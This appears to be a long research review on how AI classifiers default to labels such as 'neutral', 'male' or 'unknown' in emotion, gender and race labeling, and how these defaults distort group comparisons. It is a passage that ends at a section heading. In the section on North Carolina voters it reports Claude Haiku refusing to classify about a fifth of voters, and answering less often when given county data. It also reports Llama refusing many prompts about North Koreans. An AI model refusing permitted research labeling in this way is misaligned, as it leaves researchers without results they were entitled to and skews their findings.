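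Another test shows a similar shortage of neutral labels. Ben Khalifa and colleagues asked four open models to label the emotion in each line of a conversation. On DailyDialog, where 83% of lines are neutral, always answering "neutral" would give an F1 of about 0.91 for that class, but the models scored between 0.69 and 0.83. Their precision was probably at least 83%, so the low scores must come from low recall. If so, even the best model labeled roughly one in six neutral lines with an emotion.

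Classifiers trained on a labeled dataset can default to neutral. *Fuzzy Fingerprinting Encoder Pre-trained Language Models for Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) reports that when such classifiers mislabeled emotional lines from DailyDialog, they often labeled them neutral. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared trained systems with a language model without such training on predicting a customer's next emotion from the conversation so far. The trained systems leaned toward neutral, which made up about half the cases, while the language model chose other emotions far more often. Its accuracy was only 16% in English and 21% in Dutch, well below the roughly 50% that always answering "neutral" would achieve. A classifier can learn how common neutral is in a dataset by training on it, while a model working only from a prompt has to guess.

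Among the emotions, models have most trouble with the rare ones. These are F1 scores for Llama-70B, one of the models that Ben Khalifa and colleagues tested:

| Label | MELD | DailyDialog |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Joy or happiness | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Surprise | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Anger | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Sadness | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Disgust | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Fear | 0.33 | 0.16 |

The models often labeled disgust in MELD as anger or neutral. Rarity lowers an emotion's F1 score even if a model recognizes it as well as common emotions, because a few mistaken "fear" labels can outnumber the correct ones. Qwen-32B scored exactly 0 for "joy" on MELD but 0.56 for "happiness" on DailyDialog, so it may have used another word for joy on MELD.

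Language models overuse some emotion labels because they misread a cue. In *Emotion-Aware Speech Generation with Character-Specific Voices for Comics* (2025), a language model tended to label questions as surprise. It found 53% of the surprised lines, but only 16% of its "surprise" labels were correct, and many of the incorrect ones were on neutral questions. A system in *Few-shot text-based emotion detection* (2025) overused fear and missed about a third of the texts that expressed joy.

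Newer models score well on simpler versions of the task. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Luna on ten social media datasets in five languages. Its F1, averaged equally over joy, sadness, anger and fear, was 0.71, about 0.01 below that of a smaller model trained on each dataset. On GoEmotions, the largest dataset, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.56 and the trained model 0.78. The researchers removed neutral texts and those with more than one of the four emotions, so the test can't measure whether GPT-6 Luna overuses or underuses neutral.

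### In speech, models overuse "neutral"

Speech models often label emotional recordings neutral, even when neutral is no more common than any other class. Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *VocalAffectBench*, recorded people reading short scripts with an assigned emotion. They wrote each script to suit several emotions, so that a model had to rely mainly on delivery. The test has 40 clips for each of seven labels, and six systems classified every clip, with one answer missing:

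| True label | Labeled correctly | Labeled neutral | Given another wrong label | Times systems used this label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 183 | – | 57 | 761 |
| Happy | 98 | 85 | 57 | 247 |
| Angry | 92 | 79 | 69 | 149 |
| Sad | 92 | 110 | 38 | 247 |
| Disgusted | 53 | 106 | 80 | 129 |
| Fearful | 36 | 113 | 91 | 46 |
| Surprised | 36 | 85 | 119 | 100 |

The systems answered "neutral" 45% of the time, although only 14% of the clips were neutral. Recall for neutral was 76%, the highest of any label, but precision was 24%, the lowest. Fear was the reverse, because the systems rarely answered "fearful". Its recall was 15% and its precision was 78%.

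Some systems defaulted to "neutral" much more often than others. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered "neutral" 70% of the time and was right on 28% of the clips. Google's gemini-3.5-flash answered "neutral" 37% of the time and was the most accurate, at 44%. Voxtral answered "neutral" only 20% of the time and recognized disgust far better than the other systems, with a recall of 72.5%.

The test has a balanced mix of emotions, which can't justify this lean, though it might still suit a call center where most speech is calm. The emotions were also acted, and only one reviewer checked each clip, so some performances may sound neutral to other listeners.

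On MELD, the label GPT-4o Audio overuses, neutral, is also the most common one in the dataset. Murzaku and Rambow (2025), in *OmniVox*, found that the model labeled 64% of sad lines neutral, as well as 44% of surprised, 42% of joyful and 41% of angry ones. On IEMOCAP, a set of acted conversations where only 23% of lines are neutral, the model's biggest error was labeling 61% of angry lines "frustrated". This is hardly a default, since the two emotions are so close.

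A model that defaults to "neutral" can seem able to recognize emotions when many of the test recordings are neutral. *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (2026) tested three specialized speech models on 65 recordings, of which 38 were neutral. The models recognized 84% to 97% of the neutral recordings but none of the angry, fearful or surprised ones. One model, SenseVoice, classified about 61% of the patients' recordings correctly, the same score as always answering "neutral", and missed all 12 in which a patient expressed an emotion.

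Models may lean toward neutral when they classify speech because they extract less evidence of emotion from a voice than from words. In Murzaku and Rambow's test on MELD, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a weighted F1 of 61 out of 100 with transcripts and 44 with recordings. But the text and speech studies mostly used different models, datasets and prompts, so the medium may not be the only reason their results differ.

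### Why classifiers miss more of men's emotions

Testing a classifier against observers' labels can miss errors that the observers and the classifier share. In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) avoided this by using TalkLife, a social network where people tag their own posts with a mood. They analyzed 1.7 million posts from 146,883 users who had given their gender as male or female. Each post had one of 16 tags, such as "lonely" or "excited", which the researchers grouped into five emotions and then into positive and negative.

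They converted every classifier's output to positive, negative or neutral, and measured two kinds of error:

valence error = posts given the opposite label ÷ (posts given the opposite label + posts labeled correctly)

salience error = posts labeled neutral ÷ (posts labeled neutral + posts labeled correctly)

Suppose a classifier labels 60 of 100 sad posts "negative", 10 "positive" and 30 "neutral". Its valence error is 10 ÷ 70, or 14%, and its salience error is 30 ÷ 90, or 33%. Labeling a sad post angry counts as correct because both emotions are negative.

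The researchers preregistered their analysis of nine methods, which were trained classifiers and word lists rather than chatbots. Across the nine methods and five emotions, valence error was significantly higher for men in 43 of the 45 comparisons. It was never significantly higher for women, even when the researchers compared each of the 16 moods separately.

The researchers separately tested nine open language models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 30B, as an exploratory addition to the plan. They could run these models without sending private posts to a company. All nine made more errors of both kinds on men's posts. The models only had to choose between positive, neutral and negative, so the result does not show whether they confuse men's sadness with anger. It also does not show how larger commercial models would do.

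With so many posts, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so the size of the difference matters more. Suppose men and women are equally lonely, and a classifier detects 70% of women's lonely posts and 60% of men's. Women will then appear to express loneliness 17% more often (0.70 ÷ 0.60 = 1.17). Smirnov and colleagues calculated this false difference for each combination of method and mood. It exceeded 10% in 48% of the combinations, with a maximum of about 50%. On average it was 4% for "annoyed", 16% for "lonely" and 24% for "excited". By comparison, earlier research found that expressions of sadness in the United States rose 40% after the basketball player Kobe Bryant died.

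The classifiers saw only the text, but a neutral default applied equally to men and women can still produce a gap in salience error between them. If 60% of women's sad posts and 50% of men's contain cues strong enough to outweigh the default, the classifier will label 40% of the women's sad posts and 50% of the men's as neutral.

Neutral answers can't explain the valence errors, because the formula for those errors leaves them out. A tendency to read men as negative can't explain them either. It would increase errors on men's happy posts but reduce them on men's sad ones, and the classifiers made more errors on both. Men's posts apparently give these classifiers weaker or more misleading evidence about emotion.

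One possible reason is that men write about their feelings less clearly. Smirnov and colleagues cite research in which women were more expressive and men reported more difficulty describing feelings. They also analyzed 1,001 short descriptions of emotional events whose writers had named the emotion. Other people, who saw the descriptions without the emotion word and didn't know the writer's gender, chose the wrong emotion 27.8% of the time for men's descriptions and 23.6% for women's. Since human readers have the same difficulty, a flaw specific to machine learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

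Alternatively, classifiers may have learned mainly how women express emotion. The human result fits this explanation too, because readers may be more familiar with how women describe feelings, and classifiers trained on those readers' labels would learn their mistakes. The word lists were also compiled by people and may cover women's vocabulary better. A more direct test is to vary the gender mix of the training data, as at least one experiment has done. Men and women may also use the mood tags differently, in which case some of these "errors" would come from the tags rather than the writing.

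### Anger for men, sadness for women

Models can also choose different emotions for men and women when the prompt states the person's gender. In *Angry Men, Sad Women*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) told five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, to take the role of a man or a woman and name the main emotion that person would feel in response to an event. The 7,586 event descriptions came from an international survey in which people recalled times when they had felt a particular emotion.

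The events were the same for both roles, but the answers differed:

| Emotion | Times models gave it as a man | Times models gave it as a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 13,173 | 7,042 |
| Sadness | 6,886 | 10,635 |
| Fear | 10,604 | 12,589 |
| Pride | 3,275 | 1,392 |

Mistral-7B showed the smallest differences between the roles and the Llama 2 models the largest. When the models answered "anger" in a man's role, they also answered "anger" in a woman's role 53% of the time.

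One event was "a serious argument with a dear person". Llama 2 7B answered "anger" when responding as a man and "sadness" when responding as a woman. The woman who had reported the event had felt anger.

To compare the answers with such reports more widely, the researchers limited Llama 2 13B to the survey's seven emotions. Dividing recall by precision shows how often the model gave an emotion relative to how often respondents had reported it:

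| Emotion and role | Precision | Recall | Answers relative to reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger, as a man | 51% | 93% | 1.8 times |
| Anger, as a woman | 81% | 49% | 0.6 times |
| Sadness, as a man | 85% | 88% | 1.0 times |
| Sadness, as a woman | 46% | 98% | 2.1 times |

The model therefore used anger too often for men and too rarely for women, and it used sadness too often for women. Averaging the two roles would have hidden much of this, because the opposite errors for anger would have partly cancelled out.

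Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that the differences reflect stereotypes rather than lived experience. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that the gender differences were wrong for these events. The survey asked people to recall situations for each of seven emotions, so the mix of emotions was fixed in advance and can't show whether men are angry more often in daily life. Asking a model to play "a man" may also elicit stereotypes that it wouldn't use when reading a man's own message. All five models date from 2023.

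### When the user's identity should not matter

A chatbot with a memory may know a great deal about its user while answering a question about someone else. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, tested how this affects 15 models. They used a psychological test with questions such as what Kevin most likely feels when he unexpectedly gets a promotion (the answer is joy). They removed nine of the 42 questions because reviewers thought the answers might depend on a person's background. The models then answered the rest with and without a user profile:

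| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9% | 64.9% | 62.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6% | 69.9% | 69.5% |

For Claude and Llama, whether the user had a profile mattered much more than which profile it was. The 2.7-point gap between Claude's two kinds of users is less than one question out of 33, averaged over many profiles. The drop of more than 10 points suggests that irrelevant personal details distracted the model, whoever the user was.

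When asked for advice about emotional problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was less accurate for women and non-binary users than for men, while the reverse was true of a version of Qwen3 4B. The published results don't show which emotions the models gave in place of the correct ones, so they aren't evidence that the models chose anger for men or sadness for women.

Fang and colleagues also trained two small models on 500 examples in which the better answer ignored the profile. After training, Gemma 2 2B's 5.5-point advantage for privileged users became a 2.3-point disadvantage, and its ability to follow instructions declined by about 4 points.

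### Emotions through someone else's eyes

Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, first examined how models relate emotions. They gave Llama models 5,000 situations and recorded the probability the models assigned to each of 135 emotion words. If "joy" was usually probable when "optimism" was, but not the reverse, they treated optimism as a kind of joy. Larger models produced deeper hierarchies, with groupings that resembled those psychologists use.

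The researchers then had Llama 3.1 405B name the emotion in new scenarios from a particular person's point of view, using phrases such as "As a woman, I think the emotion involved in this situation is". The person in the prompt was an observer, not necessarily the one feeling the emotion. When the prompt included no identity, the model named the exact emotion 15% of the time and picked the correct group, out of six broad ones, 87% of the time.

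When the model answered as a person with a particular identity, it sometimes strongly favored one emotion. As a physically disabled person, it labeled 26.5% of all the scenarios "frustration". As an Asian person, it often labeled negative emotions as shame, and as a Hindu, it often labeled them as guilt. As a low-income woman, it tended to choose fear, and as a Black person, it tended to label sadness as anger. These preferences resemble defaults because one emotion replaces many others, but they change with the identity, so a test without identities would miss them.

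Okawa and colleagues compared these errors with those of 60 people who each chose among the six broad groups. Women tended to mistake anger for fear, and Black participants tended to mistake fear for anger. The model made the same errors when it took on those identities, though less strongly. It may therefore have imitated real differences in how people interpret a scene, but the study included only 28 women and 16 Black participants. GPT-4o also wrote the scenarios and in doing so set their "correct" emotions, so some of the errors may be reasonable interpretations of an ambiguous scene.

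## Classifying names when the model may answer "unknown"

Gender labels for names are easier to check than emotion labels because records show how many men and women have each name. Names also usually give more evidence of gender than the neutral questions in *DAIQ*, where a model that always answered "unknown" would have scored perfectly. A model classifying names can therefore answer "unknown" too often as well as too rarely.

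In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel gave three language models people's names and countries, with "unknown" as one of the permitted answers. They compared the models with conventional tools such as Genderize.io, which uses records of how often men and women have each first name. They used three measures:

coverage = names with a usable label ÷ all names

accuracy on labeled names = correct labels ÷ names with a usable label

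total accuracy = correct labels ÷ all names = coverage × accuracy on labeled names

If a tool labels 50 of 100 names and gets 45 right, its coverage is 50%, its accuracy on labeled names is 90% and its total accuracy is 45%. A tool that labels all 100 and gets 78 right has a lower accuracy on labeled names, 78%, but produces 33 more correct labels.

### Ten thousand Chinese names

The gender test used 10,000 Chinese given names in Pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in the Latin alphabet. Pinyin omits the characters, which often contain clues to gender. The names came from records of about 30 million shareholders in Chinese companies. Half of the names belonged mostly to women and half mostly to men, and a label counted as correct if it matched the name's majority gender.

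| Tool | Coverage | Accuracy on labeled names | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genderize.io | 79.3% | 70.4% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.4% | 87.7% | 24.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.2% | 85.1% | 7.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6% | 81.7% | 6.2% |

Haiku answered "unknown" for 91.8% of the names and Gemini for 71.6%. Total accuracy counts these answers as errors, so it can also mislead. A coin flip would provide no information but would score 50% here, far above Haiku.

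The models' higher accuracy on labeled names came partly from which names they labeled. On the 735 names that both Haiku and Genderize.io labeled, each matched the majority gender 85.4% of the time. On the 2,308 names that both Gemini and Genderize.io labeled, Gemini was still more accurate, at 87.7% to 80.9%, but its lead was smaller.

"Unknown" was often a reasonable answer, because many of these names belong to both men and women. Even a classifier that knew the majority gender of every name would be wrong about one person in five. But ambiguity explains only some of the "unknown" answers. Haiku also answered "unknown" for 88.5% of the names where more than 80% of bearers had the same gender, and Gemini did so for 63.2%.

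### Persuading or forcing a model to answer

The researchers also tried other prompts on 200 Chinese names. Each one raised coverage and lowered accuracy on the labeled names:

| Prompt | Haiku: coverage | Haiku: accuracy on labeled names | Gemini: coverage | Gemini: accuracy on labeled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8% | 94% | 26% | 94% |
| With five labeled examples | 49% | 77% | 43% | 92% |
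| Describing research on Chinese publishing | 67% | 75% | 62% | 86% |
| Asking which gender has the name more often | 100% | 55% | 81% | 81% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how accurately the models could classify the names they had first labeled "unknown". Under the last prompt, Haiku labeled 55 of every 100 names correctly, compared with 7 or 8 under the original. If its original answers stayed the same, the 92 additional answers were right about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Gemini's additional answers were right about 75% of the time. Haiku therefore seems to have answered "unknown" for names it could not classify reliably, while Gemini also did so for some names it could have classified correctly. The estimate for Haiku is uncertain because its original 94% accuracy is based on only about 16 names.

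Some tests don't allow "unknown" as an answer. Levy, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, asked ten models whether first names were male or female. Every model correctly classified the ten typical men's names and ten typical women's names. The test also included ten gender-neutral names, including Robin, Ellis and Charlie. Nine of the models each classified between six and nine of these as male, while GPT-4o classified only three as male.

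The models may default to "male", or they may have been responding to masculine associations of the names. Levy and colleagues point out that several of the names, such as Charlie and Jett, are traditionally masculine. Ten names are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Grammar can also force a model to choose a gender. *ConGA* (2026) tested translation from English into a language that marks gender more often. When the English text gave no clue to a person's gender, both models used masculine forms more often than feminine ones.

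Adding a third option doesn't always help. *Beyond Binary Gender Labels* (You, Lee et al., 2024) tested models on equal numbers of male, female and neutral American names and let them answer "neutral". GPT-3.5 correctly labeled 16% of the neutral names and Llama 3 correctly labeled 13%. Llama 2 correctly labeled 99.7%, but only because it defaulted to "neutral" for almost every name, including about 98% of the male ones.

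The definition of "neutral" made the other models look worse. A name counted as neutral if at least 10% of the babies given it in a particular year were girls and at least 10% were boys. A name that went to girls 80% of the time was therefore "neutral", although "female" would be the right guess for most people who have it.

### Whose names went unlabeled

Haiku labeled only 10.4% of the mostly female Chinese names as female, but it labeled even fewer of the mostly male names as male. These approximate figures follow from the published coverage, precision and recall:

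| Tool | Mostly female names: right / wrong / unlabeled | Mostly male names: right / wrong / unlabeled |
|---|---|---|
| Genderize.io | 62% / 20% / 19% | 50% / 27% / 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41% / 1% / 58% | 9% / 6% / 85% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% / 2% / 88% | 4% / 1% / 95% |

Gemini rarely gave a wrong label to female or male names, but it answered "unknown" more often for male names. Counting only the names it labeled would put the female share at 82%, when the true share in the sample was half. For Haiku, the figure would be 69%. Female names may contain more distinctive syllables in Pinyin, but the study didn't test this.

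Coverage also varied with the origin of the names. In a separate sample of 300 political scientists, most of them Western, Haiku gave a gender for 95.7%. Haiku and a human coder agreed on 97% of the names they both classified.

### How wrong and missing labels change a comparison

Researchers often use labels to compare groups, and the two kinds of failure can push a comparison in opposite directions. Suppose the men in a database are 54 years old on average and the women 50, a gap of 4 years. If one in five people with each label actually belongs to the other gender, the averages become:

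labeled male: 0.8 × 54 + 0.2 × 50 = 53.2

labeled female: 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 54 = 50.8

The gap shrinks to 2.4 years because each labeled group now contains members of the other.

Now suppose that every label is correct, but the classifier often answers "unknown" for older women. Half of the women are 45 and half are 55, and the classifier labels 80% of the younger women but only 20% of the older ones. The labeled women have an average age of 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 55 = 47. If the classifier labels men regardless of age, the measured gap between the average ages of men and women grows from 4 years to 7.

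Pipal, Wack and Vogel measured both effects on 19,998 voters in North Carolina, whose registration records include self-reported race, party and age. Haiku was right about the race of 89.3% of the voters it labeled, but it labeled only about half. The conventional tool pyethnicity labeled everyone and was right 78.5% of the time. On the voters Haiku labeled, pyethnicity was right 90.0% of the time, slightly more often than Haiku.

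The researchers then compared White and Black voters using Haiku's labels. To isolate the effect of missing labels, they recalculated each gap between the two groups using the true race of only the voters Haiku had labeled. The remaining distortion came from wrong labels.

| Gap between White and Black voters | True gap | Gap from Haiku's labels | Effect of wrong labels | Effect of missing labels |
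|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered as Democrats | 52.9 points | 33.8 points | −14.9 | −4.2 |
| Average age | 4.3 years | 10.3 years | +1.6 | +4.4 |

The same labels made one gap look much smaller but more than doubled the age gap. Missing labels affected the age gap a lot because the Black voters for whom Haiku answered "unknown" were 55.0 years old on average, compared with 50.1 for all Black voters. Distinctive first names may be more common among younger people, which would make their race easier to guess. Wrong labels also widened the age gap instead of shrinking it, because Haiku's errors depended on age too. The voters it labeled Black were only 42 on average.

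Filling in the missing labels with those from pyethnicity brought the estimated age gap to within about 0.1 years of the truth. However, it reduced the estimated gap in party registration even further, to 26.7 points, because some of pyethnicity's labels were wrong.

Haiku also withheld labels for reasons other than uncertainty. It refused to classify race for about a fifth of the voters. When the researchers added each voter's county to the prompt, its coverage fell from 54% to 31%. The county is useful evidence about race, so a model that abstained only when uncertain should have answered more often. The researchers suggest that the county made the prompt look more like a question about an identifiable person, which safety training may teach a model to decline.

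A missing label can itself be evidence of a voter's race. Haiku gave no usable label for 75% of Black voters and 18% of Hispanic voters, so a missing label is about four times as likely for a Black voter as for a Hispanic voter. When the researchers combined Haiku's answers, including missing labels, with estimates from surnames and addresses, accuracy rose from 74.1% to 78.3%.

### Does abstention remove a bias or move it?

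Letting a model answer "unknown" prevents some wrong labels, but the bias behind them can still affect who gets a label. Suppose the classifier from the worked example with three men to every woman answers only when it is at least 80% sure. With its 3-to-1 prior, even the strong female cue raises the probability of "female" to only 67%, so the classifier never answers "female". The share of women it wrongly labels male falls from 64% to 22%, but the share it correctly labels female falls from 36% to zero. The classifier nevertheless looks better, because its accuracy on the people it labels rises from 79.5% to about 90%.

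Researchers have found similar effects in conventional classifiers. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, let classifiers abstain when their confidence was low. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, halving the share of examples they answered raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the lowest-accuracy group and from 77% to 95% for the next lowest, so the gap between the two groups grew from 12 points to 20. On a task about hair color, accuracy for the lowest-accuracy group fell as the classifier abstained more, because it made many of its errors on that group with high confidence.

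Neutral wording can also hide a skew toward one gender. The University of Washington (2026) reported on a study of 23,800 model responses about animal characters in children's stories. Of the characters, 57% were neutral or had no stated gender, 41% were male and 2% were female, so nearly all the gendered characters were male.

An audit can miss this kind of difference if it discards refusals. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked three models about people with mental health conditions in situations such as renting a room. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Including the refusals didn't reveal the problem, because the bias detectors that could tell responses apart mostly rated a polite refusal as unbiased. One detector was 2.4 times as likely to flag a response about North Koreans as one about Americans when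 refusals were excluded, and 2.0 times as likely when they were included. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusal rates for each group separately.

The effect of an "unknown" answer depends on how the label is used. In an email greeting, "unknown" is usually the best answer to an ambiguous name, because a neutral greeting does almost no harm and a wrong one may offend. In an estimate of how many authors are women, or how two groups differ, a missing label can distort the result as much as a wrong one. Leaving labels out is safe only if the people without them resemble the rest of their group.

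Missing labels can also exclude people from efforts meant to help them. *The Legibility Gap* (Wang, Cervantez and colleagues, 2026) studied papers whose authors had used software to estimate the gender mix of the researchers they cited. In these papers, 30.8% of cited names were recognizably female, compared with 23.8% in similar papers. The share of men's names was about the same, but the share of names the software couldn't classify was 8.6 points lower. Since nobody knew the gender of the people with those names, the comparison can't show how many women among them lost citations.

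An experiment by Wang and colleagues provides more direct evidence. They had 750 Americans choose scholars to feature in an advertisement and, before the last choice, told some of them what percentage of their choices so far were women. This feedback raised the share who picked a Western woman last from 10.8% to 21.1%. The share who picked a woman from an Eastern country rose only from 8.2% to 10.8%, which could be due to chance. Chinese and South Korean participants responded similarly in a second experiment, so unfamiliarity with East Asian names is unlikely to be the main reason for the smaller increase.

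Sometimes the missing labels cover whole countries. *Researcher population pyramids*, a study of men's and women's research careers, left out Bangladesh, China, India and South Korea because its classifier couldn't infer gender accurately enough from names there. This avoided many wrong labels, but the results don't cover women in China and India, the world's two most populous countries.

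## Where the defaults come from

Researchers often attribute a model's default to its training data, but this can mean two different things. One group may appear more often than others in the text, or the text may link certain topics, jobs or styles to a group. Defaults could also come from habits in how a model answers questions, from the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, or from the rule of returning only the most probable answer. These explanations make different predictions:

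| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| One group appears more often in the training text | The model favors that group even without cues, and changing the mix in the text changes the default |
| The text links cues to groups | The answer depends on the job, topic or style |
| The model has habits of answering | The answer follows the label word, its place in the list or a preference for round numbers |
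| Later training changed the model | A chatbot has a different default from the text predictor it was built on |
| The model returns only its top answer | The default weakens when the model draws answers at random in proportion to their probabilities |

Several can be true at once. Returning only the top answer, for example, strengthens a preference that something else must have created.

### More men than women in the text

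Language models first learn by predicting the next word in huge collections of text, a stage called pretraining. "He" outnumbers "she" in three widely used collections, according to *MISGENDERED* (2023):

| Collection | "He" | "She" | "He" for each "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 552.7 million | 348.0 million | 1.6 |
| The Pile | 161.9 million | 68.0 million | 2.4 |
| Open Web Text | 15.8 million | 5.5 million | 2.9 |

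A model that reproduced these ratios would assume a man 61% to 74% of the time. The paper describes the figures both as word counts and as document counts, so the totals are uncertain. *ROBBIE* (2023) reports that masculine pronouns also outnumber feminine ones in most of the public collections it examined, by 3.78 to 1 on the technology forum Hacker News. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024) reports that 66% of words in the Pile appear with "he" and 44% with "she", although the Spanish verb form "he" may inflate the first figure.

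These counts fit a male default, but they measure who the text describes, not who wrote it. To guess who asked a question, a chatbot would need information about who writes such questions, and text that mostly describes men could still contain many questions from women. The counts also cover only gender, so they can't explain why a model outputs "35" when it has to guess an age.

*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's output with the text it had learned from. The researchers sampled documents for each of 220 occupations from Dolma, the pretraining text of the open model OLMo 7B, and counted male and female words in sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male words. The researchers then had OLMo continue neutral openings about a typical day in each job and counted the gendered words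 in its output.

OLMo followed the gender imbalances in its training text, Dolma, and exaggerated them. The average occupation was 25 percentage points from an even gender split in Dolma and 35 points from one in OLMo's output. This evidence is correlational. OLMo learned about occupations from Dolma, so something in that text is presumably responsible, but the comparison can't show whether it is the number of men, the way the text describes each job or something else.

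### Jobs that women mostly do

Stereotypes about jobs do not alone determine which gender a model assigns to an unidentifiable person. In the forced-choice test by Marin-Llobet and colleagues, all four image-reading models usually called babysitters, hairdressers, librarians and cleaners men, although women hold at least 84% of these jobs in the United States. Makeup artists were the only workers whom all four models usually called women. No job that men mostly do came out mostly female.

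A general expectation that workers are men explains this better than stereotypes about each job do. The models labeled nurses and preschool teachers female more often than construction workers, so stereotypes still had some effect. A strong enough link between a job and women could outweigh the male default, as a strong female cue does in the worked example with three men to every woman.

Qwen2-VL's explanation for one picture shows a similar conflict. The model wrote that flower shops are typically associated with women, added that the occupation isn't specific to one gender, and answered "male".

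The researchers also measured whether the model's internal representation of each picture was closer to words such as "woman" or words such as "man". For hairdressers, florists and preschool teachers, the middle layers leaned female, but the lean faded or reversed before the model answered. When the researchers gave a model only the name of a female-stereotyped job, the female lean grew stronger in the late layers instead. The male default in these tests therefore can't come only from what the language model associates with the job's name.

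Marin-Llobet and colleagues doubt that frequency alone explains the pattern, because men don't dominate the text about every occupation. The counts from Dolma weaken this objection, since female words were more common than male words for so few jobs. But those counts come from text, and these models also learned from images. Counts of men and women in the images and captions would be a better test.

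### Experiments that changed the text

Retraining a model on edited text can show whether the text causes the model's defaults. *Pythia* (2023) describes an early experiment of this kind on a family of open models. The researchers started from a saved version of each model and repeated the last 7% of pretraining with the same text in the same order, but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. For one model, they also repeated the last 21%.

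They then tested which pronoun each model assigned a higher probability for a person in a given occupation. The edited text made every model choose the stereotyped pronoun less often, and the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, came to favor the pronoun that contradicted the stereotype. Because only the pronouns differed, this is good evidence that pronouns in the training text affect a model's choices.

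The edit changed both frequency and stereotyped links, so the result doesn't separate their effects. A model that had only learned to prefer "she" would choose the stereotyped pronoun for a nurse and the opposite one for a mechanic. On a test with equal numbers of stereotypically female and male jobs, its score would move toward 50% even if its stereotypes were as strong as before. A general preference for "she" can't by itself explain why the largest model passed 50%.

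In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) turned this approach into a general method. Researchers choose the test questions, find the training documents most likely to affect the answers, edit those documents and repeat that part of the training. In one case study, they swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned the professions in the test. This reduced gender bias, but the results showed that the pronouns' gender wasn't its only cause.

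Training a model on edited text can also overcorrect its defaults. *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020) describes giving BERT, an older language model, extra training on sentences in which researchers had swapped the gendered words. This training sometimes reversed the model's link between gender and profession.

All three experiments measured links between gender and occupation. None tested what a model assumes about a user whose message contains no cue, so the causal evidence for that kind of default is indirect.

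### Training on only women or only men

In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) changed the gender mix of training data for emotion. They took 1,000 captions describing people in photographs and their surroundings, and made three versions of each: one about a man, one about a woman and one about a person of unstated gender. Six models, including GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.3 70B, then chose the person's likely emotions from a list of 26.

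Changing the gender in a caption made little difference. Across the six models, 4 of the researchers' 155 comparisons between men and women were statistically significant, fewer than the 8 or so expected by chance. These results don't establish any bias, although the researchers conclude that three of the models were biased about at least one emotion. The results don't rule out a small bias either, because the tests treated the male and female versions of a caption as unrelated, which makes consistent differences harder to detect.

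This contrasts with the strong stereotypes that Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found when models played the role of a man or a woman. Models may rely less on stereotypes when they judge someone from a detailed description than when they predict how "a man" would feel. The two studies also used different models.

Herbert and colleagues then trained one copy of Mistral 7B on 200 captions about women and another on 200 captions about men. Both copies labeled the same 1,000 captions, with all mention of gender removed. The table shows how often each copy used some of the labels:

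| Emotion | Copy trained on women | Copy trained on men |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering | 79 | 20 |
| Fatigue | 71 | 24 |
| Surprise | 102 | 36 |
| Sympathy | 544 | 403 |
| Sadness | 48 | 33 |
| Anger | 20 | 17 |
| Fear | 23 | 59 |
| Disquietment | 76 | 188 |

The two copies differed significantly on 14 of the 26 emotions. They began as the same model and were tested on the same captions, so the training data must have caused most of the difference. A few hundred examples can evidently change which emotions a model returns by default.

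The experiment can't show that gender caused the difference between the two copies. Their training sets used different photographs, which people had labelled with different emotions. If the photographs of women showed more people in pain, the model would learn to answer "pain" more often whatever their gender. The results also don't fit the familiar stereotype, since the copies hardly differed on anger and the one trained on men used "fear" more often. A better comparison would use the same captions and labels in both sets and change only the gender words. Training two copies on different random samples of the photographs of women would also show how much the choice of photographs matters.

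The experiment also doesn't settle why classifiers miss more of men's emotions, because it measured how often each label appeared, not how often the label was right.

The researchers also tried to make Mistral ignore gender. Telling it to disregard any gender bias, or to explain its reasoning, made no clear difference. Showing it a matching pair of examples, one about a woman and one about a man, produced significant gender differences for five emotions, up from one originally. When they trained it on male and female versions of 100 captions, with identical labels, no emotion differed significantly. But the original model's one significant result in 26 is about what chance would produce, so it had little measurable bias to remove.

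### A North American default in song lyrics

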